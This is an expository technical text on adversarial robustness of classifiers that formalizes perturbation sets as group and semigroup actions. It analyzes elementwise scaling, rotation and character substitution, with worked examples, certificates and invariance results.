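# Adversarial perturbations beyond additive noise: scaling, rotation and character substitution

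## Perturbation sets and adversarial risk

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed, finite list, for example "dog" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier's label changes but a person's would not. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, split the definition for images into two conditions: the classifier labels the altered image $x'$ differently from the original $x$, and $x'$ looks similar to $x$. Anyone can check the first by running the classifier. The second depends on human perception, and most researchers have replaced it with a distance that a computer can measure.

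Adversarial examples are older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early known instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters demonstrated in 2004. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in image-recognition networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". An attacker who uses them changes only the inputs to the trained model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs.

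### The usual setting

A perturbation set $S(x)$ is the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for a given input $x$. To define one for images, researchers usually treat an image with $d$ pixel values as a list of $d$ numbers, which makes it a point in the space $\mathbb{R}^d$. They then allow additive perturbations: the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ of bounded length, and $x' = x + \delta$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the standard family of lengths:

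$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = 2$, the ℓp norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length. As $p$ grows without limit, the norm becomes the largest change to any single coordinate, written ℓ∞. ℓ0 counts the coordinates that changed. The ℓp ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ contains every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. This ball is still the default perturbation set. For example, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines the attacker's problem as a search through such a ball for the vector that does the most damage.

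Adversarial risk is the expected error of a classifier $f$ when each input gives way to the worst member of its perturbation set:

$$R_S(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sup_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs $x$ and their true labels $y$. The expression inside the brackets is 1 if any member of $S(x)$ gets a wrong label and 0 otherwise. If $S(x)$ contains only $x$, the formula reduces to the ordinary error rate.

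The choice of $S$ can greatly affect adversarial risk, even in one dimension. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, that the true label says whether $x$ exceeds 0.5, and that the classifier uses the same rule, so its ordinary error is zero. If the attacker may add or subtract up to 0.1, every input between 0.4 and 0.6 is vulnerable and the adversarial risk is 10%. If the attacker may instead multiply $x$ by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, the risk is about 5%. If the label and the classifier both use a threshold of 0, the risk from addition is still 10%, but the risk from scaling is zero because multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change a number's sign.

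Adversarial risk is also harder to minimize than ordinary error. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, point out that one can minimize ordinary error by picking the more likely label at each $x$ separately. This fails for adversarial risk because the loss at $x$ depends on the labels $f$ gives throughout $S(x)$.

The most common practical response is adversarial training, which means training a model on the worst perturbed version of each example that one can find. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, writes it as two nested problems,

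$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(x+\delta, y; w)\Big],$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights, $\Delta$ for the allowed vectors and $\ell$ for the loss, a smooth stand-in for the error. The inner problem looks for a damaging $\delta$. A typical method computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, takes a small step in the direction that raises it, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The outer problem then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered example. NIST notes two costs: the repeated search makes training expensive, and accuracy on unaltered inputs usually falls.

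A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one, and NIST cites a single study that bypassed 13 published defences. A certificate is a proof that the model's prediction for a given input is constant over a stated perturbation set, so no attack within that set can change it. No useful classifier can have a certificate of the same radius for every input, because some inputs lie close to the boundary between two labels.

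Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates from a majority vote. They make many copies of the input, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, run an arbitrary base classifier on all of them and return the most frequent label. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then no additive perturbation of ℓ2 length below

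$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64. In practice one estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at radius 0.5. That radius is small: if pixel values run from 0 to 1, it pays for changing one value by half its range, or a hundred values by a twentieth each. They also proved that if one knows nothing about the base classifier beyond $p_A$ and $p_B$, the certified set is exactly an ℓ2 ball and cannot be any larger.

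### What the ball leaves out

The convention has a reasonable basis because, as Engstrom and colleagues grant, two images look alike when they are close enough in an ℓp distance. But images can also look alike when they are far apart in that distance.

Take a black image, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and put a single white pixel 10 pixels to the right of the centre. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ about the centre moves the pixel at position $(u, v)$ to

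$$(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta,\;\; u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta).$$

A 6° rotation moves the dot from (10, 0) to about (9.95, 1.05), roughly one pixel away. The two images look almost the same, but the value at (10, 0) has fallen from 1 to 0 and the value at (10, 1) has risen from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance between the images is therefore 1, the largest possible. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels to make rotations smoother, does not reduce this distance. It dims the new dot to about 0.9, but the old position still goes fully black.

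Enlarging the ball until it includes the rotated image makes it too large to be useful. In ℓ∞ distance, the ball would need a radius of 1, which includes every image, so no classifier that uses more than one label could be robust to it. (A standard radius in experiments on small photographs is 8/255, or about 0.03.) In ℓ2 distance, if the dot moves cleanly from one pixel to the next, the rotated image lies at distance √2, about 1.41, from the original, while an entirely black image lies at distance 1. Any ℓ2 ball that includes the harmless rotation therefore also includes the image with the dot erased. The ℓ0 distance is small here because only two pixels changed, but rotating an ordinary photograph changes nearly all of them.

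Researchers who use ℓp distances are aware of these problems. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures what humans see as similar, and Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) examined the mismatch in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Images that look similar can be far apart in ℓp distance, and the reverse also happens. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges from an image, which can be a small change in ℓp distance but a large one to a viewer. The most defensible reading is probably the one in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which treats the ℓp ball as a model of one kind of attacker without claiming that it captures perceptual similarity. That model fits an attacker who adds faint noise but not one who tilts the camera.

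### Describing the change instead of the distance

A more general approach starts from what the attacker does to the input. Write

$$x' = T(x, \theta), \qquad \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $T$ is a fixed rule for changing inputs and $\theta$ is a parameter that the attacker picks from an allowed set $\Theta$. The perturbation set is then $S(x) = \{T(x,\theta) : \theta \in \Theta\}$, and the formula for adversarial risk needs no other change. Additive noise is the case $T(x,\theta) = x + \theta$, with $\Theta$ a ball around zero. For rotations, $\theta$ is an angle and $\Theta$ might run from −30° to 30°.

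Several researchers use this form with different notation. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses it to certify predictions against blurring, brightness changes and rotations. Robey uses it for changes such as snowfall, where nobody can write down a formula for $T$, so a neural network has to learn it from images. Attackers can also combine transformations. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) pairs a network that relights a face with bounded additive noise, and includes a proof that the combination reaches images that neither change reaches alone.

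In these attacks, the attacker usually controls fewer numbers than with additive noise. Additive noise can change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image independently, whereas a rotation has one parameter. An attacker can therefore try many angles, even with only black-box access. Attacks with a small $\Theta$ can still be effective. Engstrom and colleagues sharply reduced the accuracy of image classifiers using only small rotations and shifts.

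Any change to an image can be written as an additive perturbation by setting $\delta = T(x,\theta) - x$, and Li and colleagues do this in their proofs. But this $\delta$ is different for every image and often has a large norm. As the angle varies, the rotated copies of one image trace out a curve in $\mathbb{R}^d$, and a ball large enough to contain the curve also contains many other images.

Awasthi and colleagues ask whether any classifier attains the lowest possible adversarial risk. They name three alternatives to additive perturbations and observe that all three are semigroup actions, which are roughly families of changes that can be applied one after another.

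The first is elementwise scaling, which multiplies each input value by its own factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the input (200, 50, 0) can become (180, 55, 0). The 200 can change by up to 20 and the 50 by up to 5, but the 0 cannot change. An ℓ∞ ball that allows the same change to the 200 needs radius 20, which would also let the 0 become 20.

Awasthi and colleagues define rotation as multiplying the whole input vector by a rotation matrix close to the identity. For example, a 6° rotation takes the vector (1, 0) to about (0.995, 0.105). They cite Engstrom and colleagues for experiments with this perturbation on images, but those experiments turn the picture by applying a 2 × 2 matrix to the *position* of each pixel. A rotation of $\mathbb{R}^d$ acts instead on the list of pixel *values*, so it can mix the brightness of pixels at opposite corners.

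The third perturbation, character substitution, replaces one character of a text with another. "The food was excellent" becomes "The food was excellemt", and a reader hardly notices. A text of 100 lower-case letters has 2,500 possible single substitutions, so the perturbation set is finite and an attacker could list it.

A typo of this kind has no natural length in $\mathbb{R}^d$. If the letters are numbered from 1 to 26, replacing "a" with "b" is a change of size 1 and replacing "a" with "z" is a change of size 25, although "a" and "z" are neighbours on an English keyboard. If each letter instead has its own coordinate, set to 1 where the letter occurs and 0 elsewhere, every substitution has the same ℓ2 length, √2. Measuring length then amounts to counting typos, and almost every point of the surrounding ball corresponds to no text. It makes more sense to count the edits directly, usually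 with edit distance, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another.

### Three meanings of "scaling"

The word "scaling" causes confusion because researchers use it for three different operations on images. The white dot shows the difference.

Elementwise scaling multiplies each pixel value by its own factor. A factor of 0.95 dims the dot from 1 to 0.95 without moving it. Li and colleagues study contrast changes, which are similar except that every pixel shares the same factor.

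Li and colleagues, however, use "scaling" to mean zooming, which enlarges or shrinks the content of the picture about its centre while the image keeps its dimensions. A zoom by a factor of 1.1 moves the dot from 10 pixels off centre to 11. The attacker controls one number, the zoom ratio.

The third meaning is resampling an image to another size, as software does when it shrinks a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 250 by 250 before passing it to a classifier. Only one pixel remains for every sixteen, and whether the dot survives can depend on which pixels the shrinking program reads. The resizing is a fixed step in the victim's software that the attacker cannot change. The attacker instead alters the large image beforehand so that its shrunken copy shows something different. Researchers call this an "image-scaling attack", but "image-resizing attack" avoids confusion with the other two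 meanings.

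## Group and semigroup actions on inputs

Awasthi and colleagues class two of their three semigroup actions, elementwise scaling and rotation, as group actions too. In a group action, every change can be undone by a change in the same family. This is true of complete families, such as all rotations or scaling by all positive factors. An attacker can use only the small changes in each family, which on their own often lack the properties of the full family.

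### The definitions

A semigroup is a non-empty set $G$ with a rule that combines any two elements $g$ and $h$ into an element $gh$ of the same set. The rule must be associative, so that $(gh)k = g(hk)$. Worrall and Welling (2019), in *Deep Scale-spaces*, use semigroups to model changes to images that destroy information. They list what a semigroup needs in order to be a group:

- an identity $e$, with $eg = ge = g$ for every $g$
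- an inverse $g^{-1}$ for every $g$, with $g^{-1}g = gg^{-1} = e$

A semigroup with an identity is a monoid, whether or not it has inverses. The positive integers form a semigroup under addition. Including 0 gives a monoid, and also including the negative integers gives a group.

An action assigns to each $g \in G$ a map $x \mapsto g\cdot x$ on inputs such that $(gh)\cdot x = g\cdot(h\cdot x)$, so applying $h$ and then $g$ has the same effect as applying $gh$ once. If $G$ has an identity element, that element must leave every input unchanged. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, give the example of rotation, where turning an object by one angle and then by another is the same as turning it by the sum of the two.

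The orbit of $x$ is the set $\{g\cdot x : g \in G\}$ of everything the family can turn $x$ into. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insect that remains the same insect after a 90° turn. When $G$ is a group, every input belongs to exactly one orbit, because if $g$ takes $x$ to $y$, its inverse takes $y$ back to $x$. In a semigroup, $y$ may be reachable from $x$ while $x$ is not reachable from $y$.

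An attacker can usually apply only a subset $\Theta$ of $G$, so the perturbation set of an input $x$ is $S(x) = \{g\cdot x : g \in \Theta\}$. If $\Theta$ contains the inverse of each of its elements, the perturbation sets are symmetric, meaning that $x'$ is in $S(x)$ exactly when $x$ is in $S(x')$. If $\Theta$ also contains the identity and the product of any two of its elements, it is a subgroup of $G$.

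### Scaling by positive factors

In elementwise scaling, an element of $G$ is a list of $d$ positive factors, one for each input value. These lists form a group under elementwise multiplication. The identity is the list of ones, and the inverse of a list replaces each factor $g_i$ with $1/g_i$. *Learning with Category-Equivariant Representations for Human Activity Recognition* (Maruyama, 2025) treats the gains of motion sensors in the same way, with one positive factor for each sensor.

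The allowed factors, however, lie between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and this interval does not contain the inverse of every factor in it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the inverse of 0.9 is about 1.11, which exceeds the maximum of 1.1. An attacker can scale the value 1.0 down to 0.9, but can scale 0.9 up only to 0.99. In general, after shrinking a value by the largest allowed amount, an attacker can scale it back only to $1-\varepsilon^2$ times its original size.

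This asymmetry affects the formula for adversarial risk. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that a two-label classifier labels +1. To compute the risk, Awasthi and colleagues need the inputs that an attacker can move *into* $A$. For additive perturbations, they replace this set with the inputs that an attacker can reach *from* $A$, and they justify the step by the symmetry of the ball. A derivation from the definitions shows that the same step fails for scaling:

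$$\{x : g\cdot x \in A \text{ for some } g\in\Theta\} \;\neq\; \{g\cdot a : a\in A,\; g \in\Theta\}.$$

Suppose that $A$ contains all numbers from 1 upwards. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can move $x$ into $A$ if $1.1x \geq 1$, so $x$ must be at least about 0.909. Starting from $A$, the attacker can reach everything from 0.9 upwards. For example, the attacker can reach 0.905 from $A$ but can't move 0.905 into $A$, since $0.905 \times 1.1 = 0.9955$. Applied to scaling, the additive formula would therefore wrongly count inputs between 0.9 and about 0.909 as vulnerable.

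Replacing the interval with $[e^{-\delta}, e^{\delta}]$ solves the problem, because the inverse of $e^t$ is $e^{-t}$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the factors run from about 0.905 to 1.105. For positive inputs, taking logarithms then gives

$$\log x'_i = \log x_i + t_i, \qquad |t_i| \leq \delta,$$

which is an ordinary additive perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\delta$. A value of 0 has no logarithm, but scaling cannot change it anyway. The two intervals differ by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$, so the choice hardly matters in an experiment with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A proof that relies on inverses, on the other hand, needs the symmetric interval at any $\varepsilon$.

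Neither interval is a subgroup. Multiplying by 1.1 eight times gives a factor of 2.14, and the powers of any factor other than 1, or of its inverse, eventually exceed every bound. A limit on a single change therefore does little to constrain an attacker who can alter the same input repeatedly.

### Rotations of the pixel vector

A rotation of $\mathbb{R}^d$ is a matrix $R$ that preserves all lengths and angles and does not mirror the space. These matrices form a group. Awasthi and colleagues call a rotation small if

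$$\sup_{\|x\|_2=1} x\cdot Rx \;\geq\; 1-\varepsilon.$$

For a unit vector $x$, the product $x\cdot Rx$ is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and its rotated copy. The supremum is the cosine for the direction that moves least. In three dimensions, every rotation leaves an axis fixed, and along that axis the cosine is 1. Every rotation therefore counts as "small", even a half-turn.

The definition is little better in an even number of dimensions, where any rotation consists of separate turns in perpendicular planes and the condition limits only the smallest turning angle. For an image with 150,528 values, a matrix that reverses the sign of all but two of them would still count as a small rotation.

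Replacing the supremum with an infimum makes the definition match its apparent intent. The condition then applies to the direction that moves most, so the cosine of every turning angle must be at least $1-\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, no angle can exceed 8.1°. The inverse of a rotation turns by the same angles in the opposite direction, so the allowed set contains its inverses, without the asymmetry of scaling. It is still not a subgroup, because two 8° turns in the same plane and direction make a 16° turn, which exceeds the limit.

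One can also derive exactly which inputs the corrected condition lets an attacker reach. They are all the vectors that have the same length as $x$ and lie within 8.1° of it. To reach such a vector $x'$, one turns the plane that contains both $x$ and $x'$ and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. The distance between them satisfies

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \leq \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,\|x\|_2,$$

which is about 14% of the length of $x$ when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The perturbation set is thus a cap on a sphere, inside an ordinary ℓ2 ball. The attacker chooses $d-1$ numbers almost freely, with the one restriction that the total length stays the same. This is much closer to additive noise than to tilting a camera.

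### Rotations of the picture

Tilting a picture moves pixel values to new positions. To compare this with a rotation of the pixel vector, consider the brightness along a circle around the centre of an ideal picture without pixels. One can write it as a sum of waves, or angular harmonics, where the $m$-th wave repeats $m$ times around the circle. If $\varphi$ is the position on the circle, turning the picture by $\theta$ changes a wave $\cos(m\varphi)$ into

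$$\cos(m(\varphi-\theta)) = \cos(m\theta)\cos(m\varphi) + \sin(m\theta)\sin(m\varphi).$$

A turn by $\theta$ acts as a rotation by $m\theta$ in the plane spanned by $\cos(m\varphi)$ and $\sin(m\varphi)$. A turn of 6° therefore rotates the first harmonic by 6°, the fifth by 30° and the fifteenth by 90°. Maruyama uses the same fact for sensor readings over time. Shifting a window of $T$ readings by $t$ places, with the end wrapping round to the start, changes the phase of the $r$-th frequency by $2\pi rt/T$.

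In a circle of 60 pixels that alternate between light and dark, a 6° turn moves every value one place along, so each light pixel becomes dark and each dark pixel becomes light. Measured from mid-grey, every brightness value changes sign, which is the furthest a rotation can move the vector of values. For a picture with detail up to the thirtieth harmonic, the corrected condition with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would allow picture rotations of only up to about 0.27°. Similarly, when the white dot moves cleanly to the next pixel, the old and new pixel vectors are at right angles.

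Conversely, almost every small rotation of the pixel vector changes the picture in a way that tilting the picture cannot. Robustness to one kind of rotation is therefore poor evidence of robustness to the other.

Rotations form a group on an unbounded plane, but Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo (2026) point out in *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* that most rotations do not map a bounded region $D$, such as an image frame, onto itself. A rotation $g$ gives only a partial map, from the part of $D$ that stays inside the frame to the part where it lands. For example, rotating a square photograph by 45° moves its corners outside the frame, and rotating it back does not restore them. Ibort and colleagues describe such partial maps with groupoids, in which two transformations can be combined only where the result of one is a valid starting point for the other. They mention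 partial group actions and inverse semigroups as alternatives.

Rotations of a square pixel grid by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form an exact group. Other angles require interpolation, so two rotations of 6° produce a blurrier image than one rotation of 12°. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) notes more generally that some transformations are groups in theory but lose the group properties in practice. Treating small rotations as a group action is therefore an approximation, and a proof about a real image pipeline has to account for the error.

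### Changing characters

Character substitution can be described as a set of maps of the form "set position $i$ to the letter $a$". Each map applies to every text and leaves texts with no position $i$ unchanged. Setting the first letter to "r" turns both "cat" and "bat" into "rat", so no map can undo the change for both words.

Combining these maps gives instructions such as "set position 1 to r and position 3 to n". If two instructions set the same position, the later one replaces the earlier. The combinations form a semigroup, and adding the instruction to change nothing makes it a monoid, but the substitutions still have no inverses. This matches Awasthi and colleagues' classification of character substitution as a semigroup action and not a group action.

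The same edits can also be described by maps that do form a group. These maps shift the letter at position $i$ by $k$ places in the alphabet, with "a" following "z". Shifting the first letter of "cat" by 15 places gives "rat", and shifting it another 11 gives "cat" again, because 15 and 11 add up to 26, the length of the alphabet. Every shift has an inverse, and shifts at different positions do not affect each other.

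A single shift can turn a letter into any of the other 25, and so can a single setting. The two descriptions therefore give every text the same one-edit neighbours and every classifier the same adversarial risk. Whether an attack is a group action or only a semigroup action can depend on how it is described. The label also does not determine whether perturbation sets are symmetric. Substitutions give symmetric sets under either description, since a second substitution can always restore the original letter. Scaling by factors in the interval $[1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon]$ gives asymmetric sets, although the factors come from a group.

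Awasthi and colleagues also study a simpler perturbation that swaps the letters at two given positions. They prove that an optimal robust classifier exists for a finite set of these swaps. Every swap is its own inverse, so the texts that an attacker can move into a set are the same as those reachable from it. The replacement that fails for scaling is therefore valid here.

### Blur and downsampling

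Some common changes to images have no inverse under any description. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and a number $t > 0$ sets its strength. Blurs combine by addition, so that

$$\text{blur}_s(\text{blur}_t(x)) = \text{blur}_{s+t}(x).$$

Worrall and Welling take this rule from scale-space theory, which studies an image together with all its blurred versions. Li and colleagues build certificates on rules of this kind and call such transformations resolvable. Since $s$ and $t$ are both positive, further blurring can never restore a sharper image. The family also has no identity, because a blur of strength zero is the limit of ever weaker Gaussian blurs and not itself a Gaussian blur. Adding the identity gives a monoid.

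Downsampling (resampling to a smaller size) also composes. Keeping every second pixel in each direction, and then every fourth of those that remain, is the same as keeping every eighth. This discards 63 of every 64 pixels, so a great many large images have the same small copy, and image-resizing attacks exploit this.

Careful software blurs an image before shrinking it, because fine detail otherwise turns into false patterns. Worrall and Welling show how much blur makes the combined operation a semigroup action too. If the image already has a blur of strength $s_0$ and its new width is a fraction $a$ of the old one, the additional strength should be

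$$t = \frac{s_0}{a^2} - s_0.$$

With $s_0 = 0.25$, halving an image requires a blur of strength 0.75. Halving it again requires another blur of 0.75, but the pixels are now twice as wide. Blur strength scales with the square of pixel width, so the second blur equals 3 in the original units. The total is 3.75, which is what the formula gives for shrinking the image to a quarter in one step.

Worrall and Welling's other examples of one-way changes include covering part of a scene and normalising the lighting. *Scale Equivariant Neural Networks with Morphological Scale-Spaces* (2021) adds erosion, which replaces each pixel with the darkest value nearby, and dilation, which uses the brightest. Erosion would remove the white dot, and nothing in the resulting image would show where it had been.

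### What invariance guarantees

A classifier $f$ is invariant under an action of $G$ if $f(g\cdot x) = f(x)$ for every $g$ in $G$ and every input $x$. An attacker limited to changes from $G$ cannot alter the predicted label of such a classifier, so its adversarial risk equals its ordinary error rate.

Maruyama proves a version of this for random changes. Suppose a model computes a representation $I(x)$ that is the same for $x$ and $g\cdot x$, and predicts from $I(x)$ alone. Then its expected loss under any random choice of $g$ equals its expected loss without the changes. The proof substitutes $I(g\cdot x) = I(x)$ at each input separately, so it also works for the worst $g$. It never uses an inverse, so the guarantee extends to monoids such as blurring and character settings.

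Without inverses, though, an invariant classifier $f$ may have to give two inputs the same label even when neither can be transformed into the other. If $g\cdot x = h\cdot y$, then $f(x)$ must equal $f(y)$. A classifier that is invariant to setting the first letter must give "cat" and "bat" the same label because both can become "rat". One that is invariant to downsampling must give the same label to all large images with the same small copy, however different those images look.

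Small allowed changes also add up. Suppose that no factor between 0.9 and 1.1 ever changes the label of any input. Eight such factors lead from 1 past 2, and enough of them connect any two positive numbers, so the classifier must be constant on the entire orbit. The same argument applies to small rotations and single character edits. How much a classifier can still distinguish then depends on the size of the orbits, which one can derive for each family:

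| Complete family of changes | Orbit of an input | What an invariant classifier can still use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate positive factor for each value | All inputs with the same pattern of signs and zeros | Signs and zeros |
| Rotations of the pixel vector | All vectors of the same length | The length |
| Alphabet shifts at every position | All texts with the same number of characters | The number of characters |
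| Swaps of any two letters | All rearrangements of the text | How often each letter occurs |
| One positive factor for the whole input | All positive multiples of the input | Everything except overall strength |
| Quarter-turns of a square picture | At most four pictures | Everything except which side is up |

For the three perturbations that Awasthi and colleagues name, exact robustness at every input would leave a classifier almost no information for telling inputs apart, so the realistic aim is to make vulnerable inputs rare. If scaling is limited to one common factor, or rotation to a few rotations, full invariance discards much less of that information.

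Maruyama's experiment, an example of the less resource-intensive kind, uses phone sensor recordings of six activities and a simple linear classifier. To obtain invariance, Maruyama divides each sensor's signal by its overall size, combines the three axes into a single magnitude, and keeps the strength of each frequency but not its phase. The test recordings had random time shifts, random gains between 0.7 and 1.4, and random sensor orientations. Averaged over five draws, a classifier trained on the raw signals got 17.7% right, about the same as guessing, and one trained on the new features got 64.2%.

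These were random changes, not attacks. The guarantee also does not cover two amplitude features, which still vary with the gain. It assumes that readings pushed off one end of the window reappear at the other, whereas a real delay would bring in new readings. Because the frequency features discard phase, they cannot separate two signals that differ only in phase.

If a representation is not invariant, Maruyama bounds the resulting change in expected loss by

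$$L_\ell\, L\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\psi(g\cdot x) - \psi(x)\|_2.$$

Here $\psi$ is the representation, and $L$ and $L_\ell$ limit how fast the predictor and the loss can change. The bound is useful only if the representation moves little on average. Unlike the exact result, it does not extend to the worst case, because the average movement can be small even when a few movements are large.

Canonicalization also achieves invariance, by picking one representative from each orbit, for example by turning every picture upright before classifying it. Schmidt and colleagues train a network to estimate the required correction. They note that this network has no mathematical guarantee, so an attacker may be able to fool it instead of the classifier.

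Invariance can also strengthen a certificate for additive noise. Schuchardt and colleagues consider attackers who make a small change to $x$ and then apply any element of a group:

$$S(x) = \{g\cdot x' : g\in G,\; d(x,x')\leq\varepsilon\},$$

where $d$ is a distance that the group preserves. If $f$ is invariant and has a certificate for all $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, then $f(g\cdot x') = f(x') = f(x)$, and the certificate covers the larger set at no extra cost. For a classifier that is invariant to quarter-turns, a certificate of ℓ2 radius 0.5 would also cover every upside-down copy with that much noise, although those copies usually lie far outside the original ball.

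*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) makes a related argument about networks with built-in symmetry. The margin of such a network, meaning the winning label's lead over its rivals, is the same throughout an orbit. Robustness is therefore uniform across the orbit but not necessarily high. If noise can easily change the label of one picture, it can do the same to every rotated copy just as easily.

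These guarantees ensure that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label is invariant to every transformation. The group therefore has to suit the task. Schuchardt and colleagues note that ignoring rotation may be desirable when outlining cell nuclei, but would prevent a system that reads handwritten digits from telling a 6 from a 9.

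## Multiplying each input value by a factor near one

In elementwise scaling, the attacker replaces an input $x$ with

$$x' = s\circ x, \qquad x'_i = s_i x_i, \qquad 1-\varepsilon \leq s_i \leq 1+\varepsilon,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. "Scaling" here means this operation, not zooming or resizing.

The $i$-th value changes by at most $\varepsilon|x_i|$, so large values can change most, as *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) points out for faulty sensors. Zeros stay fixed, so an attacker can fade a pen stroke but can't draw a new one on a background of zeros.

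The way software stores an image determines which pixels have the value zero. Many programs shift pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.5 to 0.5 before classification. Multiplying the shifted values can change black, which is now −0.5, but not mid-grey, which is now 0.

If the values lie between 0 and 1, scaling changes each by at most $\varepsilon$, so every scaled input lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original. A certificate for that ball therefore also covers scaling. For example, a certificate at the common radius of 8/255 covers all factors between about 0.97 and 1.03. At equal $\varepsilon$, scaling is never stronger than an additive ℓ∞ attack, which may be one reason few researchers have studied it.

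### The linear case

A linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot x$ and predicts a label from its sign. Suppose that the score is positive and the attacker wants to lower it. Scaling changes the score by $\sum_i (s_i-1)w_ix_i$. Each term contains only one factor, so the attacker can choose the factors separately, shrinking $x_i$ where $w_ix_i$ is positive and enlarging it where $w_ix_i$ is negative. The lowest possible score is

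$$w\cdot x - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_ix_i|, \qquad \text{against} \qquad w\cdot x - \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

for additive noise of up to $\varepsilon$ per value.

Take $w = (2, -1, 3)$, $x = (0.5, 0.1, 0)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The original score is $1 - 0.1 + 0 = 0.9$. The worst scaling turns $x$ into (0.45, 0.11, 0), with a score of 0.79. The worst additive noise turns it into (0.4, 0.2, −0.1), with a score of 0.30. Half of the additive damage comes from the third value, which has the largest weight but no signal to scale. (If the values are brightnesses that can't go below zero, additive noise reaches only 0.60.)

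To change the label in this example, additive noise needs an $\varepsilon$ above 0.15 and scaling needs one above 0.82. In general, the threshold for scaling is

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\sum_i|w_ix_i|}.$$

If all the terms $w_ix_i$ have the same sign, the threshold is 1, and the attacker would have to erase the input. Scaling is most dangerous when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. With $w = (1,-1)$ and $x = (1, 0.95)$, the score is 0.05, and multiplying the two inputs by 0.95 and 1.05 respectively changes it to about −0.05.

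The threshold for scaling does not depend on the units of the inputs. Dividing every input by 10 and multiplying every weight by 10 leaves each product $w_ix_i$ unchanged, but additive noise of the same size then changes the output ten times as much. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes how rescaling the inputs changes the adversarial risk of regression under additive attack.

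### Searching for the factors

In a neural network, the best choice for one factor depends on the others, so the attacker has to search. A convenient way is to write $s_i = e^{t_i}$ and follow the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to $t_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial t_i} = x'_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_i}.$$

The attacker starts with every $t_i$ at 0 and repeats the step

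$$t_i \leftarrow \text{clip}\Big(t_i + \alpha\,\text{sign}\Big(x'_i\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_i}\Big),\; \log(1-\varepsilon),\; \log(1+\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and "clip" moves a value that has left the allowed interval back to its nearer end. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the interval runs from −0.105 to 0.095. Finally, the attacker multiplies each $x_i$ by $e^{t_i}$ and caps the result at the maximum pixel value.

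This attack is the usual additive one, except that each component of the gradient is multiplied by $x'_i$. The gradient is therefore zero for any pixel whose value is zero. For other pixels, the attack uses only the gradient's sign, so a dim pixel changes by the same percentage as a bright one. On the linear example, the search ends with factors of 0.9 and 1.1 for the first two values and a result of 0.79.

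Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, took logarithms in this way to attack chest X-rays. A bias field is a smooth unevenness in brightness from the imaging equipment, which one can model as a factor for each pixel. The search fooled the network, but the resulting field looked like noise because the constraint doesn't require neighbouring factors to be similar, as they would be in a real bias field.

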